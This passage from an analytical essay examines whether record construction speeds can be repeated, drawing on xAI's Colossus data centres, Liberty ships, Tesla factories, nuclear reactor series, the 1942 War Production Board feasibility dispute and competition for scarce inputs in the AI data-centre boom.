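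| Condition | What others could copy | What was scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Converting an empty building | Large empty factories with heavy power feeds |
| Power | Using mobile turbines until the grid is ready | The turbines, and spare grid capacity in Memphis |
| Chips | Little beyond ordering early | Early delivery of 100,000 H100s |
| Cooling | The liquid-cooling design | Water, in places with less of it |
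| Money | Raising or spending several billion dollars | Little, for the largest technology companies |
| Local consent | Talking to officials early | Places willing to accept the project this quickly |

A second large company could have had the money and the cooling, but chips and power were much scarcer. Fortune (2025) reports that the head of the Memphis utility warned the city council that xAI's planned expansion to a million chips might be impossible without new infrastructure. A rival building nearby would have faced the same problem.

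The building and local consent are harder to classify. The factory was unusual but not unique, since SemiAnalysis reports that xAI later bought a warehouse for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. One city's approval doesn't prevent another's, but a city may become less willing after its first project. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney describes the constant drone heard by residents near the newer site's turbines and a lawsuit by the civil rights group NAACP over the lack of permits.

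Power supply is an example of why the two columns need to be separate. Cleanview, an energy-data firm, contrasts xAI's four-month build with waits of more than five years for grid power in places such as Virginia, and says many other companies have since pursued similar strategies. The idea spread easily, but each company that adopts it needs its own turbines.

Prefabrication is another method that builders can copy. They order a power room from a factory and bolt it into place instead of wiring one on site. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 sites that use some form of prefabrication, and estimates that it can shorten construction by about 36%, or seven to nine months. Ordinary builders can use it without special access, but suppliers have limited factory space and some favour larger projects.

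### Can someone create the conditions?

The conjunction argument is weakest where it relies on favourable conditions arising by luck. Someone has to turn an empty factory and spare turbines into a data centre, and a builder who wants speed can look for whatever is missing. In Patel's interview *Elon Musk*, Musk says he repeatedly tackles whatever is limiting speed at the time. He also says that powering the later site took a number of "miracles in series". This resembles the conjunction argument, but his team brought the miracles about deliberately.

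Builders have good reason to try. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. For a site of 150 megawatts, each month of delay would then cost $125–150 million, which would pay for a lot of expensive generators. (A cluster used only for training earns nothing directly, so the estimate is a rough guide.)

A government can change the rules as well as pay. New York's mayor changed them for the Empire State Building's steel. In June 2026 the US Department of Justice asked a court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, arguing that cutting off the turbines would threaten AI innovation and national security. A capable AI planner might have neither money nor legal power, but it could check every vacant factory in a country, order slow equipment early and notice a missing permit before it delayed work.

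If this kind of ability became common, favourable conditions could coincide much more often. In the example with six conditions, suppose every project had a sponsor who could secure each one with probability 0.9. Small improvements multiply across conditions just as small shortfalls do, so all six would coincide in 53% of projects, up from 11%.

Some favourable conditions depend on getting priority over others, which not everyone can have. When X received its chips early, Tesla's were delayed by months, according to Fox Business. Musk also bought APR Energy, whose mobile turbines can generate more than a gigawatt, for an estimated $1 billion (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company*). The purchase gave him control of more turbines but did not add any to the world's supply.

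The six-condition example can show how much this matters. Suppose again that every sponsor is strong, but that suppliers can meet the demand for certain inputs in only half of projects, however capable the sponsors are. If chance decides separately who gets each scarce input, the results are:

| Conditions limited by supply | Projects with all six conditions |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| One | 30% |
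| Two | 16% |
| Three | 9% |

When three inputs are scarce, making every sponsor strong reduces the share of projects that meet all six conditions to slightly below the original 11%. Strong sponsors could previously get all three inputs by outbidding weak ones. When all sponsors are equally strong, one project gets the chips and another gets the turbines, so both have to wait for the inputs they lack.

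Giving one project priority doesn't always delay another. Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024) reports that Musk defended the diversion by saying Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on. If so, the diversion put chips to use that would otherwise have sat idle, and Tesla's later deliveries may not have held up any of its work.

A state could use the same principle deliberately. If it gave all three scarce inputs to the same half of projects, instead of leaving each one to chance, 36% of projects would have all six conditions, four times as many, with no extra chips or turbines. The other half of projects would have none of the three inputs.

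No allocation could raise the share above 50% unless suppliers produced more of the scarce inputs. For gas turbines, that may mean building more foundries first. Musk told Patel that only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes, and that SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make their own.

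## Whether fast builders repeated their records

If a record builder kept up the pace on later jobs, the speed probably came from method more than luck, or at least from conditions that lasted. If the industry average also moved towards the record, other builders could use the method too. Many record projects, such as the Pentagon, were built only once, so they provide no evidence either way. The best evidence comes from American wartime shipyards, which built more than two thousand ships of the same design.

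### Liberty ships

The US Maritime Commission ordered Liberty ships, which were simple cargo ships, in bulk from 1941. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), the economist Peter Thompson counts 2,580 ships of the standard design, built by 16 yards in four years, by far the longest production run of any ship.

The most famous of them is the *Robert E. Peary*, built at a yard in Richmond, California, in November 1942. Reports that it took under five days cover only the time to launch. Maritime Reporter (2014) gives 4 days, 15 hours and 26 minutes to launch and another three days for fitting out. The total was 7 days, 14 hours and 29 minutes, according to the French Ministry of Culture's *Liberty ship*.

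The Richmond yard never came close to that again. Thompson calls the ship a publicity stunt and notes that the yard's next fastest took 25 days. His figures for the four largest yards, counted from laying the keel to delivery, are:

| Yard | Liberty ships built | First ship | Fastest ship | Last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 159 days | 7 days (next fastest 25) | 27 days |
| Oregon | 330 | 253 days | 20 days | 25 days |
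| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 244 days | 28 days | 40 days |
| Calship, Los Angeles | 336 | 273 days | 31 days | 48 days |

Excluding the *Peary*, the last ship at each yard took 8% to 55% longer than that yard's fastest. The last ship's build time isn't the yard's average, but it does show that yards could build an ordinary ship at close to their best working pace.

The average build time across all yards also fell. Maritime Reporter puts it at 42 days by the middle of the war, and the French ministry gives 70 days for the whole programme, including the slow early ships. The mid-war average was still more than five times the *Peary*'s time, but less than twice Richmond's second-best. Richmond's second-best time would therefore have been a fairly good basis for a forecast in 1942, while the *Peary*'s record would have been a bad one.

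The *Peary*'s construction time was also counted only from when workers laid the keel. By that point, much of the work on a Liberty ship was usually done. Workers welded steel plates into large sections in a separate part of the yard, and cranes then lifted the sections into the building berth, known as a way. For the *Peary*, the yard assembled far more of the ship in advance than usual.

At the Oregon yard, the time per ship fell from 253 days to 20 at best, a factor of nearly 13, while labour per ship fell from 1.06 million hours to 294,000 at best, a factor of 3.6. Much of the saving in days therefore came from doing work before the keel was laid, or from having more people work at once.

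The ordinary records were still real. Yards were short of slipways, so clearing each one sooner let them build more ships. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, reports that time on the slipways fell by 80% between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth, with a round being one ship from each slipway. In mid-1943 the Oregon yard needed 17 days per round, which with 11 slipways works out to a launch about every 37 hours. A single ship finished in a week adds very little to a yard's output, especially if other ships have to wait for the crews and sections it used.

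### What the learning curve explains

Economists often describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve. If the first ship takes *H*₁ hours of labour, the *n*th takes

*H*(*n*) = *H*₁ × *n*⁻ᵇ,

where *b* sets how quickly the hours fall. Each doubling of total output multiplies the hours by 2⁻ᵇ. Thompson cites a 1945 study which found that each doubling at the Liberty yards cut labour by 12–24%.

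If each doubling of output cuts hours per ship by 20%, for example, *b* is about 0.32. A yard whose tenth ship takes a million hours would then need 800,000 for its twentieth and 640,000 for its fortieth. The first doubling takes ten more ships and the second takes twenty, so progress slows even though the percentage stays the same.

The same formula can describe calendar time. Richmond took 159 days to build its first ship and 27 to build its 351st, an average reduction of about 19% each time the total number of ships built doubled, over eight and a half doublings. A company that builds four factories gets only two doublings. At Richmond's rate, the company's fourth factory would take about a third less time than its first, and there's no particular reason to expect construction times to fall as quickly for factories as for ships.

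The formula describes the improvement but not its cause, which people usually assume is practice. Thompson went through the Liberty programme's records in the National Archives and found that both the ship and the yards' equipment had changed during the programme. For decades, economists had treated the programme as an unusually clean example of improvement through practice because both seemed to have stayed the same.

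Some early ships took longer to build because the yards were unfinished. Calship laid one keel on 14 January 1942 and delivered the ship 157 days later. The next ship, begun two weeks after the first, took 119 days. Two weeks is too short for learning to explain a 38-day difference. Thompson attributes it to some ways having only just gained proper access to the prefabrication area. He estimates that low productivity on roughly the first dozen ships may explain half of the wartime growth in output per worker.

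The yards also kept buying equipment. The Commission eventually authorised about three times the $9.1 million it first approved for Calship, and the later money paid for bigger cranes, automatic welding and more prefabrication space. Because this investment grew along with the number of ships built, a study without data on equipment would attribute the gains from equipment to practice.

But managers may have known which cranes to buy because they had already built some ships, which would make investment one of the ways a yard learns. The Commission's vice-chairman, Admiral Vickery, told Congress that yards often asked for money because people kept thinking of something new they wanted. Thompson answers that the big investments at Calship followed sudden increases in orders, first after Pearl Harbor and then after heavy losses to submarines. They could both be right if orders determined when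 the money arrived and experience guided how the yard spent it.

Quality fell too. Of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships, 63 later developed fractures, 19 of them serious enough to endanger or sink the ship. Thompson estimates that as labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000, the chance of a fracture rose from almost nothing to nearly a third. Design changes in spring 1943 cut the chance to about one in ten. Some welders on bonus pay had filled joints with loose metal and welded over the top. But the body that coordinated safety inspections had also deliberately favoured speed, telling yards in early 1942 that early completion mattered more than full durability. That may well have been right in the middle of a submarine campaign.

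Thompson concludes that after accounting for equipment, unfinished yards, quality and longer working hours, learning by doing explains almost nothing more. That is probably too strong, because the accounting covers a single yard and depends on what he calls "creative guesswork" about how quickly new equipment came into use. By his own estimate, quality explains only a small part of what people had attributed to practice, but equipment clearly explains much of it.

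A new builder that started with a finished yard might not need to complete 300 ships before reaching the pace of the 300th. But it would first need the yard, and Vickery testified that building one and getting it really producing took about a year.

The Liberty yards may also be unrepresentative of wartime industry. Their production sped up, but output per unit of labour and capital across American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*.

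### Tesla's factories

The 168 days for Tesla's Shanghai plant are working days, counted from permitting to final electrical work, according to *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) from PMI, a professional body for project managers. That is nearly eight calendar months with a five-day week, or about six and a half with a six-day week. Forecasters who read the figure as five and a half months have therefore assumed a pace that the plant probably didn't achieve.

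Other sources give longer times because they measure to the first cars rather than to the completed building. The B1M, a construction channel, dates preparatory work to December 2018 and groundbreaking to January 2019. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) reported that the company had built the plant in 10 months and started trial production. Sixth Tone's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Ready for Production* repeats the 10-month figure, while Denain and Rivière give eight months for the same step. Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019) reported that Tesla delivered the first cars on 30 December.

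Tesla was already planning its next two car plants, near Berlin and in Texas. A comparison by 42HOW (2022), a Chinese car-industry site, gives 843 days before the Berlin plant received approval for production in early March 2022, about five times the 168 days for the Chinese plant. Counting back 843 days gives mid-November 2019, when Tesla announced the Berlin plant, so the German figure includes months of planning that the Chinese figure leaves out.

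Measuring from the first work on site to the first deliveries is fairer. For the later Shanghai plant, which makes large batteries for power grids, the end point in the table is the first finished product.

| Plant | First work on site | First deliveries or product | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, cars | December 2018 | December 2019 | About 12 months |
| Near Berlin, cars | February 2020 | March 2022 | About 25 months |
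| Texas, cars | August 2020 | April 2022 | About 20 months |
| Shanghai, batteries | May 2024 | February 2025 | About 9 months |

By this measure, the Berlin plant took about twice as long as the first Shanghai plant, not five times as long. Berlin's time is counted from the start of tree clearing and would be a few months shorter if counted from the first foundations. The Texas plant took only slightly less time than Berlin.

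Tesla didn't repeat its Shanghai speed in Germany or the United States, although it had a recent success to copy and was building a similar kind of car. German permits explain some of the delay in Berlin, where the plant had to wait for final approval before it could sell anything, but they can't explain the delay in Texas. The pandemic probably slowed both plants, and Tesla was also introducing new production methods, so the comparison with Shanghai is imperfect.

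Tesla repeated its speed in Shanghai. Teslarati, a Tesla news site, reports that the battery plant took seven months to build, with trial production at the end of 2024. *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*, from the local government of the Lin-gang Special Area, puts the battery plant's first product nine months after construction started. This is reasonable evidence that Tesla could still build quickly there five years later, but weak evidence that it had become faster, because a battery plant is simpler than a car plant with its own presses and paint shop.

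Local conditions seem to matter more than the company in Tesla's case. Its first Shanghai plant reached trial production in eight to ten months, only a little faster than the usual Chinese factory, while its Berlin and Texas plants were both close to the Western norm of about two years. The Shanghai time looks like a spectacular record by American standards but was a good result by Chinese ones. That makes it much more repeatable in China, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could achieve the same pace elsewhere.

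### Colossus and the other AI campuses

xAI had less time to forget how it built its first data centre in Memphis, because it began Colossus 2 in the same area the following year. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry in a directory based on satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the start of the first project to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared at the old factory. That is nine days earlier than Musk's 122-day count implies. For the second, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has land clearing beginning beside an existing building on 28 February 2025.

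The directory estimates IT power, meaning the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone. Counting from those two dates gives:

| Stage | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First large block | 139 MW after 131 days | 239 MW after 233 days |
| Second | 278 MW after 299 days | 490 MW after 402 days |
| Third | 340 MW after 454 days | 946 MW after 472 days |

xAI did not open Colossus 2 in 122 days, but its first block was much larger. Both sites added about one megawatt a day up to that point. After roughly 15 months, Colossus 2 had nearly three times the capacity that Colossus 1 had at the same age.

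Colossus 2 is a good example of a builder repeating a record, and arguably beating it. The numbers are rough, since Epoch AI expects about a fifth of the power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. But Colossus 2 would still be well ahead of its predecessor at 15 months even if its estimate were off by that factor.

xAI also repeated the conditions. It again started from an existing building and again used gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, this time putting them just across the state line in Mississippi. The second project therefore shows that the approach worked twice for the same company in the same place. It can't show how the company would do with an empty field and a grid connection.

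Other builders have been slower. Epoch AI's directory allows a comparison of the time to reach one gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other equipment. The figures below are converted from IT power using the directory's usual multipliers, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the others.

| Campus | Land clearing | First large block | About 1 GW in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | After 13–15 months |
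| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | After 25 months |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | After about 29 months |

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives the dates for Indiana, where Amazon built a campus that Anthropic uses. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the dates for Texas, where the developer Crusoe built the first site of OpenAI's Stargate programme. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings in Texas opened around the start of November 2026.

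In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gave a median of two to two and a half years from land clearing to one gigawatt, so xAI's Colossus 2 was about twice as fast as usual. For the new Milam site in Texas, that median gives a date at the start of 2028, but Epoch forecasts full operation at the end of that year because it considers delays more likely than speedups. Too few gigawatt campuses have been finished to tell whether the median is moving towards xAI's time.

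Even the fastest builder was slower than the forecasts. Bisnow reported that Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that New Carlisle would pass one gigawatt in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. On the dates above, all three were between two and four months late. Those delays are small for projects of this size, but the forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead, and all the errors were in the same direction.

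Abilene is a useful test because Crusoe had to put up eight similar buildings on the same site. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Crusoe began putting up the first two in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operational, the fastest time Cleanview had measured. It started the next two in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but they still weren't online in June 2026.

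This looks like regression to the mean, but part of the contrast depends on when a building is counted as finished. Epoch AI thinks only one of the first two buildings was fully running after 12 months and that the other took about 15. It estimates that the next pair opened in late May 2026, after about 14 months. Even if Cleanview is right that they opened later, they probably took only a little longer than the slower of the first two. Crusoe may never have had a repeatable 12-month method, and it set its schedule as though the other buildings would match the one that took 12 months.

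The later buildings weren't catching up with the first one's pace, either. In April 2026, Epoch AI moved the expected opening of the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Yet the campus as a whole added capacity faster in its second year, because Crusoe was working on several buildings at once. Capacity went from 206 megawatts to 824 in the ten months to November.

Abilene also had reliability problems, as the ships with cracked hulls did. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

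Amazon's record is also mixed. It had 398 megawatts running at New Carlisle 16 months after clearing land. At another Amazon campus, Epoch AI estimates that the first 284 megawatts took nearly 21 months and that no more buildings opened in the following year, while New Carlisle's capacity more than doubled.

### Nuclear reactors

Reactors are a harder test than data centres because each one takes years to build and a safety regulator has to approve the design and the work. Several countries have still built long series of nearly identical reactors. The times below run from the first concrete to the first electricity supplied to the grid. They are based on dates in the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database and rounded to the nearest half-year.

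| Series | Reactors | Fastest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 900 MW | 34 | 4.5 years | 5.5 years |
| France, 1,300 MW | 20 | 6 years | 7 years |
| France, N4 (about 1,500 MW) | 4 | 8.5 years | 10 years |
| South Korea, OPR-1000 | 12 | 4 years | 4.5 years |
| South Korea, first APR-1400s | 4 | 7 years | 10 years |
| China, CPR-1000 | 16 | 4 years | 5 years |
| China, first AP1000s | 4 | 8.5 years | 9 years |

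In the three series with the shortest times, the median reactor took at most about a year longer than the fastest. For these series, the record is a decent guide to how long the next build will take, if it uses the same reactor design in the same country.

In France, each new reactor model took longer to build than the last. After the 1973 oil crisis, the state utility, EDF, ordered dozens of reactors from one supplier. It moved to a larger model in the late 1970s and a still larger one, the N4, in the 1980s. Size accounts for some of the added time, but the N4 took about three years longer to build than the model before it and was only slightly larger.

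Costs rose too, but estimates of the increase differ. Grubler (2010), in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up*, estimated that the real cost per kilowatt roughly tripled over the programme, and called this negative learning by doing. He had to infer the cost of individual reactors from EDF's yearly spending. After France's public audit office released actual construction costs in 2012, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, found a much smaller increase. They also found that costs fell when EDF repeated reactors of the same size and type. These findings suggest that much of the blame for rising costs lies with the decision to keep changing the reactors' size and type rather than with repetition.

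South Korea's experience is similar. The first two reactors in its OPR-1000 series took about five years each, and those begun around 2000 took a little over four, a real improvement but a tiny one next to that of the Liberty ships. Construction times then roughly doubled when the country moved to the larger APR-1400. The new design was not the only cause. Regulators discovered in 2013 that suppliers had forged test results for safety cables, and replacing the cables in the first two APR-1400s added to the delay.

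In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, China did not match its speed on a familiar reactor design when it built a new one. Between 2008 and 2010 it was starting CPR-1000 reactors, which descend from the French 900 MW design, and the world's first AP1000s, a new American design. The CPR-1000s usually took about five years and the AP1000s about nine. The country, the decade and much of the supply chain were the same, but different Chinese companies led the two programmes, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

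### Why some builders kept their pace

A standard design is the best-supported condition for repeating a record. The Liberty yards and the faster reactor series all had one, and reactor construction times rose sharply in all three countries when builders moved to a new model. A standard design probably helps because the drawings are finished before work starts, suppliers already have the tooling, and somebody has already found the mistakes.

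The evidence on location comes mainly from Tesla, which built quickly twice in Shanghai and at an ordinary pace elsewhere. Location includes factors such as permits, contractors and nearby suppliers. By 2022, more than 95% of the parts used at the Shanghai car plant came from local suppliers, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Celebrates 1,000,000th Electric Car Produced In Shanghai*. Tesla could send its own engineers to Germany, but it couldn't move that supply base there.

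Steady orders justify buying equipment that speeds up construction. Calship got bigger cranes because the government kept ordering more ships. A builder that expects only one order, or fears that the customer will leave, has less reason to invest in speeding up later projects. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion at Abilene, and Crusoe had to find another customer for the capacity, which was eventually Microsoft.

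It is less clear how much keeping the same workers matters. Earlier research suggested that Liberty shipbuilders quickly forgot much of what they had learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records and found a much lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero. If the rate was that low, high turnover may do little harm where the equipment and the division of tasks stay in place.

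That finding covers yards that never stopped building, so it doesn't show that an industry can stop for a decade and resume at its old pace. France started building its last N4 reactor in 1991 and its next reactor, Flamanville 3, in 2007. Flamanville 3 was also a new design, and it took 17 years to supply electricity. The gap and the new design coincided, so nobody can say how much of the delay each caused.

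AI might help with some of these conditions. A system that had managed one project could keep every drawing and a record of every mistake, then manage the next hundred projects without the original staff. It could also make a standard design more attractive by adapting the site to the design. But this would help most with later copies of a factory. A rapidly changing economy also needs first copies, and the first Liberty ships, APR-1400s and AP1000s all took far longer than established builds of the same period or later ones.

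## Building many facilities at once: competition for shared inputs

The builders who repeated their records worked on one or a few sites at a time, so they could outbid other projects for scarce inputs. They would lose that advantage if many projects tried to build at record speed at once. One company can pay extra to move to the front of the queue for gas turbines, but if every company pays the same premium, the order of the queue stays the same and the turbine makers earn more.

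### Ten plants and four turbines a year

Suppose ten power plants break ground on the same day. Each needs one turbine, and suppliers can deliver only four a year, or one every three months. If a plant takes *B* months to build and suppliers deliver *s* turbines a month, the *k*th plant opens in month

max(*B*, *k*/*s*).

With *s* = 1/3, the tenth turbine arrives in month 30, so the tenth plant cannot open before then.

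| Construction time | Turbines a year | First plant opens | Average opening | Tenth plant opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | Month 12 | Month 18.3 | Month 30 |
| 6 months | 4 | Month 6 | Month 16.8 | Month 30 |
| 6 months | 8 from the start | Month 6 | Month 9.2 | Month 15 |
| 6 months | 4, then 8 from month 18 | Month 6 | Month 15.3 | Month 24 |

Halving construction time opens the first plant six months sooner, but it brings the average opening date forward by only six weeks and doesn't change when the tenth plant opens. If building continues for years, four plants open each year regardless of how fast the crews work. Doubling turbine output helps far more, although much of the benefit is lost if turbine makers need 18 months to expand.

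Now suppose builders need six months and the owner of the tenth plant pays to go first. That plant opens 24 months earlier, in month 6 instead of month 30, but eight of the other plants each open three months later, so the total waiting time is unchanged. Someone looking only at the fast plant would see a record build and might credit its crew rather than its place in the queue.

Some inputs are easier to divide than a turbine, and that can make things worse. Suppose the shortage is of electricians, and there are enough of them to finish one plant every three months if they all work on it. If they take the plants one at a time, the first opens in month 3 and the tenth in month 30. If they spread themselves evenly over all ten, every plant opens in month 30. Starting everything at once then delays nine plants and speeds up none. (In practice a whole region's electricians would get in each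 other's way on one site, so the best plan is somewhere in between.)

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

The United States faced this problem nationally in 1942. In January, President Roosevelt created the War Production Board (WPB), headed by Donald Nelson. The board was nominally in charge of war production, but Nelson let the Army and Navy keep placing contracts without its approval.

Government officials already gave each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to complete higher-rated contracts first. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), an official could avoid blame for delays by giving every contract the top rating, A-1. A-1 ratings became so common that they were little more than a "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added even higher ratings.

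Nelson also set up a small Planning Committee. The economist Robert Nathan chaired it, and Simon Kuznets, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, led its research. The committee estimated what the economy could produce and compared that with what the government had ordered.

The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) show that at its first meeting, on 20 February 1942, the committee thought the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105–110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943, out of about $125 billion. The plans for 1942 had totaled $35 billion in December 1941, but the government had since added merchant ships, naval construction, new plants and more aid to allies, which brought the total to $47 billion. Nelson decided to try for $47 billion anyway.

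Other counts were higher. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the wartime government, reports that in January the WPB added up the services' incomplete programmes and got about $60 billion for 1942. The Army's supply programme alone was $62 billion in February.

Kuznets finished a longer study in March. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute, summarises the study. Kuznets expected the country to run short of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder in 1942, and of steel and aluminium in 1943. He also found that the armed forces, arms factories and civilian economy together needed more people than the country had.

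By summer these shortages had closed scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines for short periods, according to *Full Tide of War*. On 6 October Nathan told the WPB's board that the programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion and were impossible. The official history puts the excess at about $45 billion, which implies that the WPB thought about $70 billion was feasible.

General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, agreed with the economists that production needed better scheduling but disagreed with almost everything else in their work. He called their data unreliable and recommended that their report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He also argued that the gap between their estimates and the military's goals was too small to justify changing the goals. He would rather trust the President, Nelson and officers who knew about production than a board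 of "economists and statisticians".

The dispute mattered because the Army's leaders wanted to invade Europe in 1943, and the economists' estimates implied that the weapons would not be ready until 1944. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the dispute as one of the turning points that determined how large those forces became. Some people wanted to settle it by putting the WPB under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Roosevelt and Congress never agreed.

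The economists won. General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, reluctantly came to agree with them, and Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the Joint Chiefs to revise their whole programme. The Army had reduced its 1942 programme from $62 billion in February to $45 billion in April and $38 billion in May, then raised it to $40 billion in September. On 12 November it fell to $31 billion, roughly what industry delivered that year. Only seven weeks of the year remained, so that last cut mostly brought the programme into line with what had already happened, and the cuts to the 1943 programme probably mattered more.

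Somervell's criticism of the data had some merit, because the economists had been slightly too pessimistic. *Full Tide of War* reports that industry beat their theoretical maximum for 1942 by 10%. That implies about $44 billion of output, which was still well below the $60 billion the services had requested.

### Why feasible programmes added up to an infeasible total

Each programme was plausible by itself. If the Navy, the Army and the merchant fleet each need 45% of the country's steel plate, each can show that there is more than enough for its own plans, but together they need 135%. An officer who knew only about tanks could not have found the mistake.

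The official history *Full Tide of War* describes "everybody getting in the way of everybody else" as excess demand spread from producers to their suppliers. Each procurement officer placed contracts wherever he could find a producer. The producers hired workers and ordered machines, steel, valves and bearings. Those orders exceeded what the suppliers could make, so the suppliers also tried to expand, which required still more workers and machines.

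Competition also led manufacturers to overstate their needs to get as much material as possible, according to HistoryNet. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, compared the agencies to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone". WPB staff found yards holding steel that they couldn't use for 18 months, while other yards urgently needed steel for ships to protect convoys from submarines. Some supply officers also ordered too early, trying to complete equipment in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years.

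The excess also unbalanced production. Factories ran ahead of schedule on easy items and fell behind on the difficult parts needed with them. A shipyard might have enough steel for every ship it planned to build that quarter but too few valves or motors. Escort ships, plants for high-octane aviation fuel and synthetic rubber plants all needed the same valves, pumps and heat exchangers. Time's *business struggle for power* reports that the official in charge of the rubber programme had to settle for 43.6% of what he wanted.

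Even the finished weapons competed for shipping, because they all had to go overseas. Somervell assumed that each soldier sent abroad would need at least 10 tons of cargo space, up from 7.9 tons in the First World War. The Planning Committee therefore asked whether the country should build tanks for an army it might be unable to transport.

A smaller programme could thus produce more usable weapons than a larger one, as with the electricians who finish plants one at a time. The WPB argued that impossible goals unbalanced production and made officials miss targets for more important items.

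### From a queue to rationing

The WPB also changed how it shared out materials. In November 1942 it announced the Controlled Materials Plan, designed by Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board that September. The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and it worked in steps:

1. The Army, the Navy and the other agencies that ordered goods estimated how much of each metal they would need.
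2. The WPB compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount.
3. Each agency reduced its own programme to fit, then divided its metal among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed allotment numbers down to their subcontractors, and the mills accepted orders that carried one.

An allotment number worked like a ration coupon. A high priority rating had only put its holder ahead of others, so officials could issue any number of high ratings. The WPB tried to keep allotments close to what the mills could produce, though it sometimes issued slightly more to keep the mills under pressure. Even so, agencies requested 27.5% more carbon steel for the last quarter of 1943 than the WPB expected the mills to supply.

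Landon-Lane and Rockoff dispute the claim that the plan rescued American war production. Historians have often made that claim because munitions output rose by nearly 80% between 1942 and 1943. The timing supports Landon-Lane and Rockoff, since the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when monthly munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. They found no sign that total output accelerated afterwards.

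Many allotments went unused. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel that the War Production Board had allotted them. Agencies that badly needed metal would not have left allotments unused, so the shortage was probably almost over. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and each then declined because orders fell.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff's evidence is weaker on whether the cuts in the programme, which came months earlier, worked. Total output did not accelerate after those cuts either, although ammunition output did from February 1943. But the cuts may have prevented worse bottlenecks, and that would not be visible in output figures. The simplest explanation for the end of the shortages is that new mills and factories had opened and the military was asking for less. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the slow start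 may have been due only to the time it took to build the plants.

### What the war economy achieved

The shortages did not prevent an enormous expansion. In four years American industry made 296,000 aircraft and 102,000 tanks, and shipyards launched more than 87,000 naval vessels, most of them small, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *gearing up victory*. Measured at 1943 costs, munitions output grew as follows:

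| Year | Munitions output | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $2.8 billion | – |
| 1941 | $8.5 billion | 3.0 |
| 1942 | $31.6 billion | 3.7 |
| 1943 | $56.4 billion | 1.8 |
| 1944 | $61.3 billion | 1.1 |

The economy as a whole grew far more slowly than munitions production. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* reports that gross national product rose by 52% between 1939 and 1944, or about 9% a year. Industrial output tripled, or grew about 25% a year, a doubling time of just over three years. Munitions production could grow faster because it started from almost nothing and could take workers, metal and factories from other uses. An industrial base trying to expand every industry at once has fewer resources to divert in this way.

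Gropman denies that this was a miracle. The United States had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans that kept bombers away from its factories. It also had spare labor, since about 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. Consumer spending rose during the war, so the munitions did not come simply from cutting household consumption.

### The data-centre boom

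The AI data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026 poses the same problem. Dozens of developers are competing for the same generators, transformers, chips and electricians, and no agency like the WPB is adding up their orders.

The campuses that outsiders can watch have not been very late so far. The three that Epoch AI forecast in 2025 were running only two to four months behind. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis rejected a claim that half of the American capacity due that year had been cancelled, and argued that people had misunderstood most of the bottlenecks, which were solvable. But these judgements are based mainly on projects that reached construction. A developer who can't get a grid connection or a transformer may never break ground, and satellite images would not show that delay.

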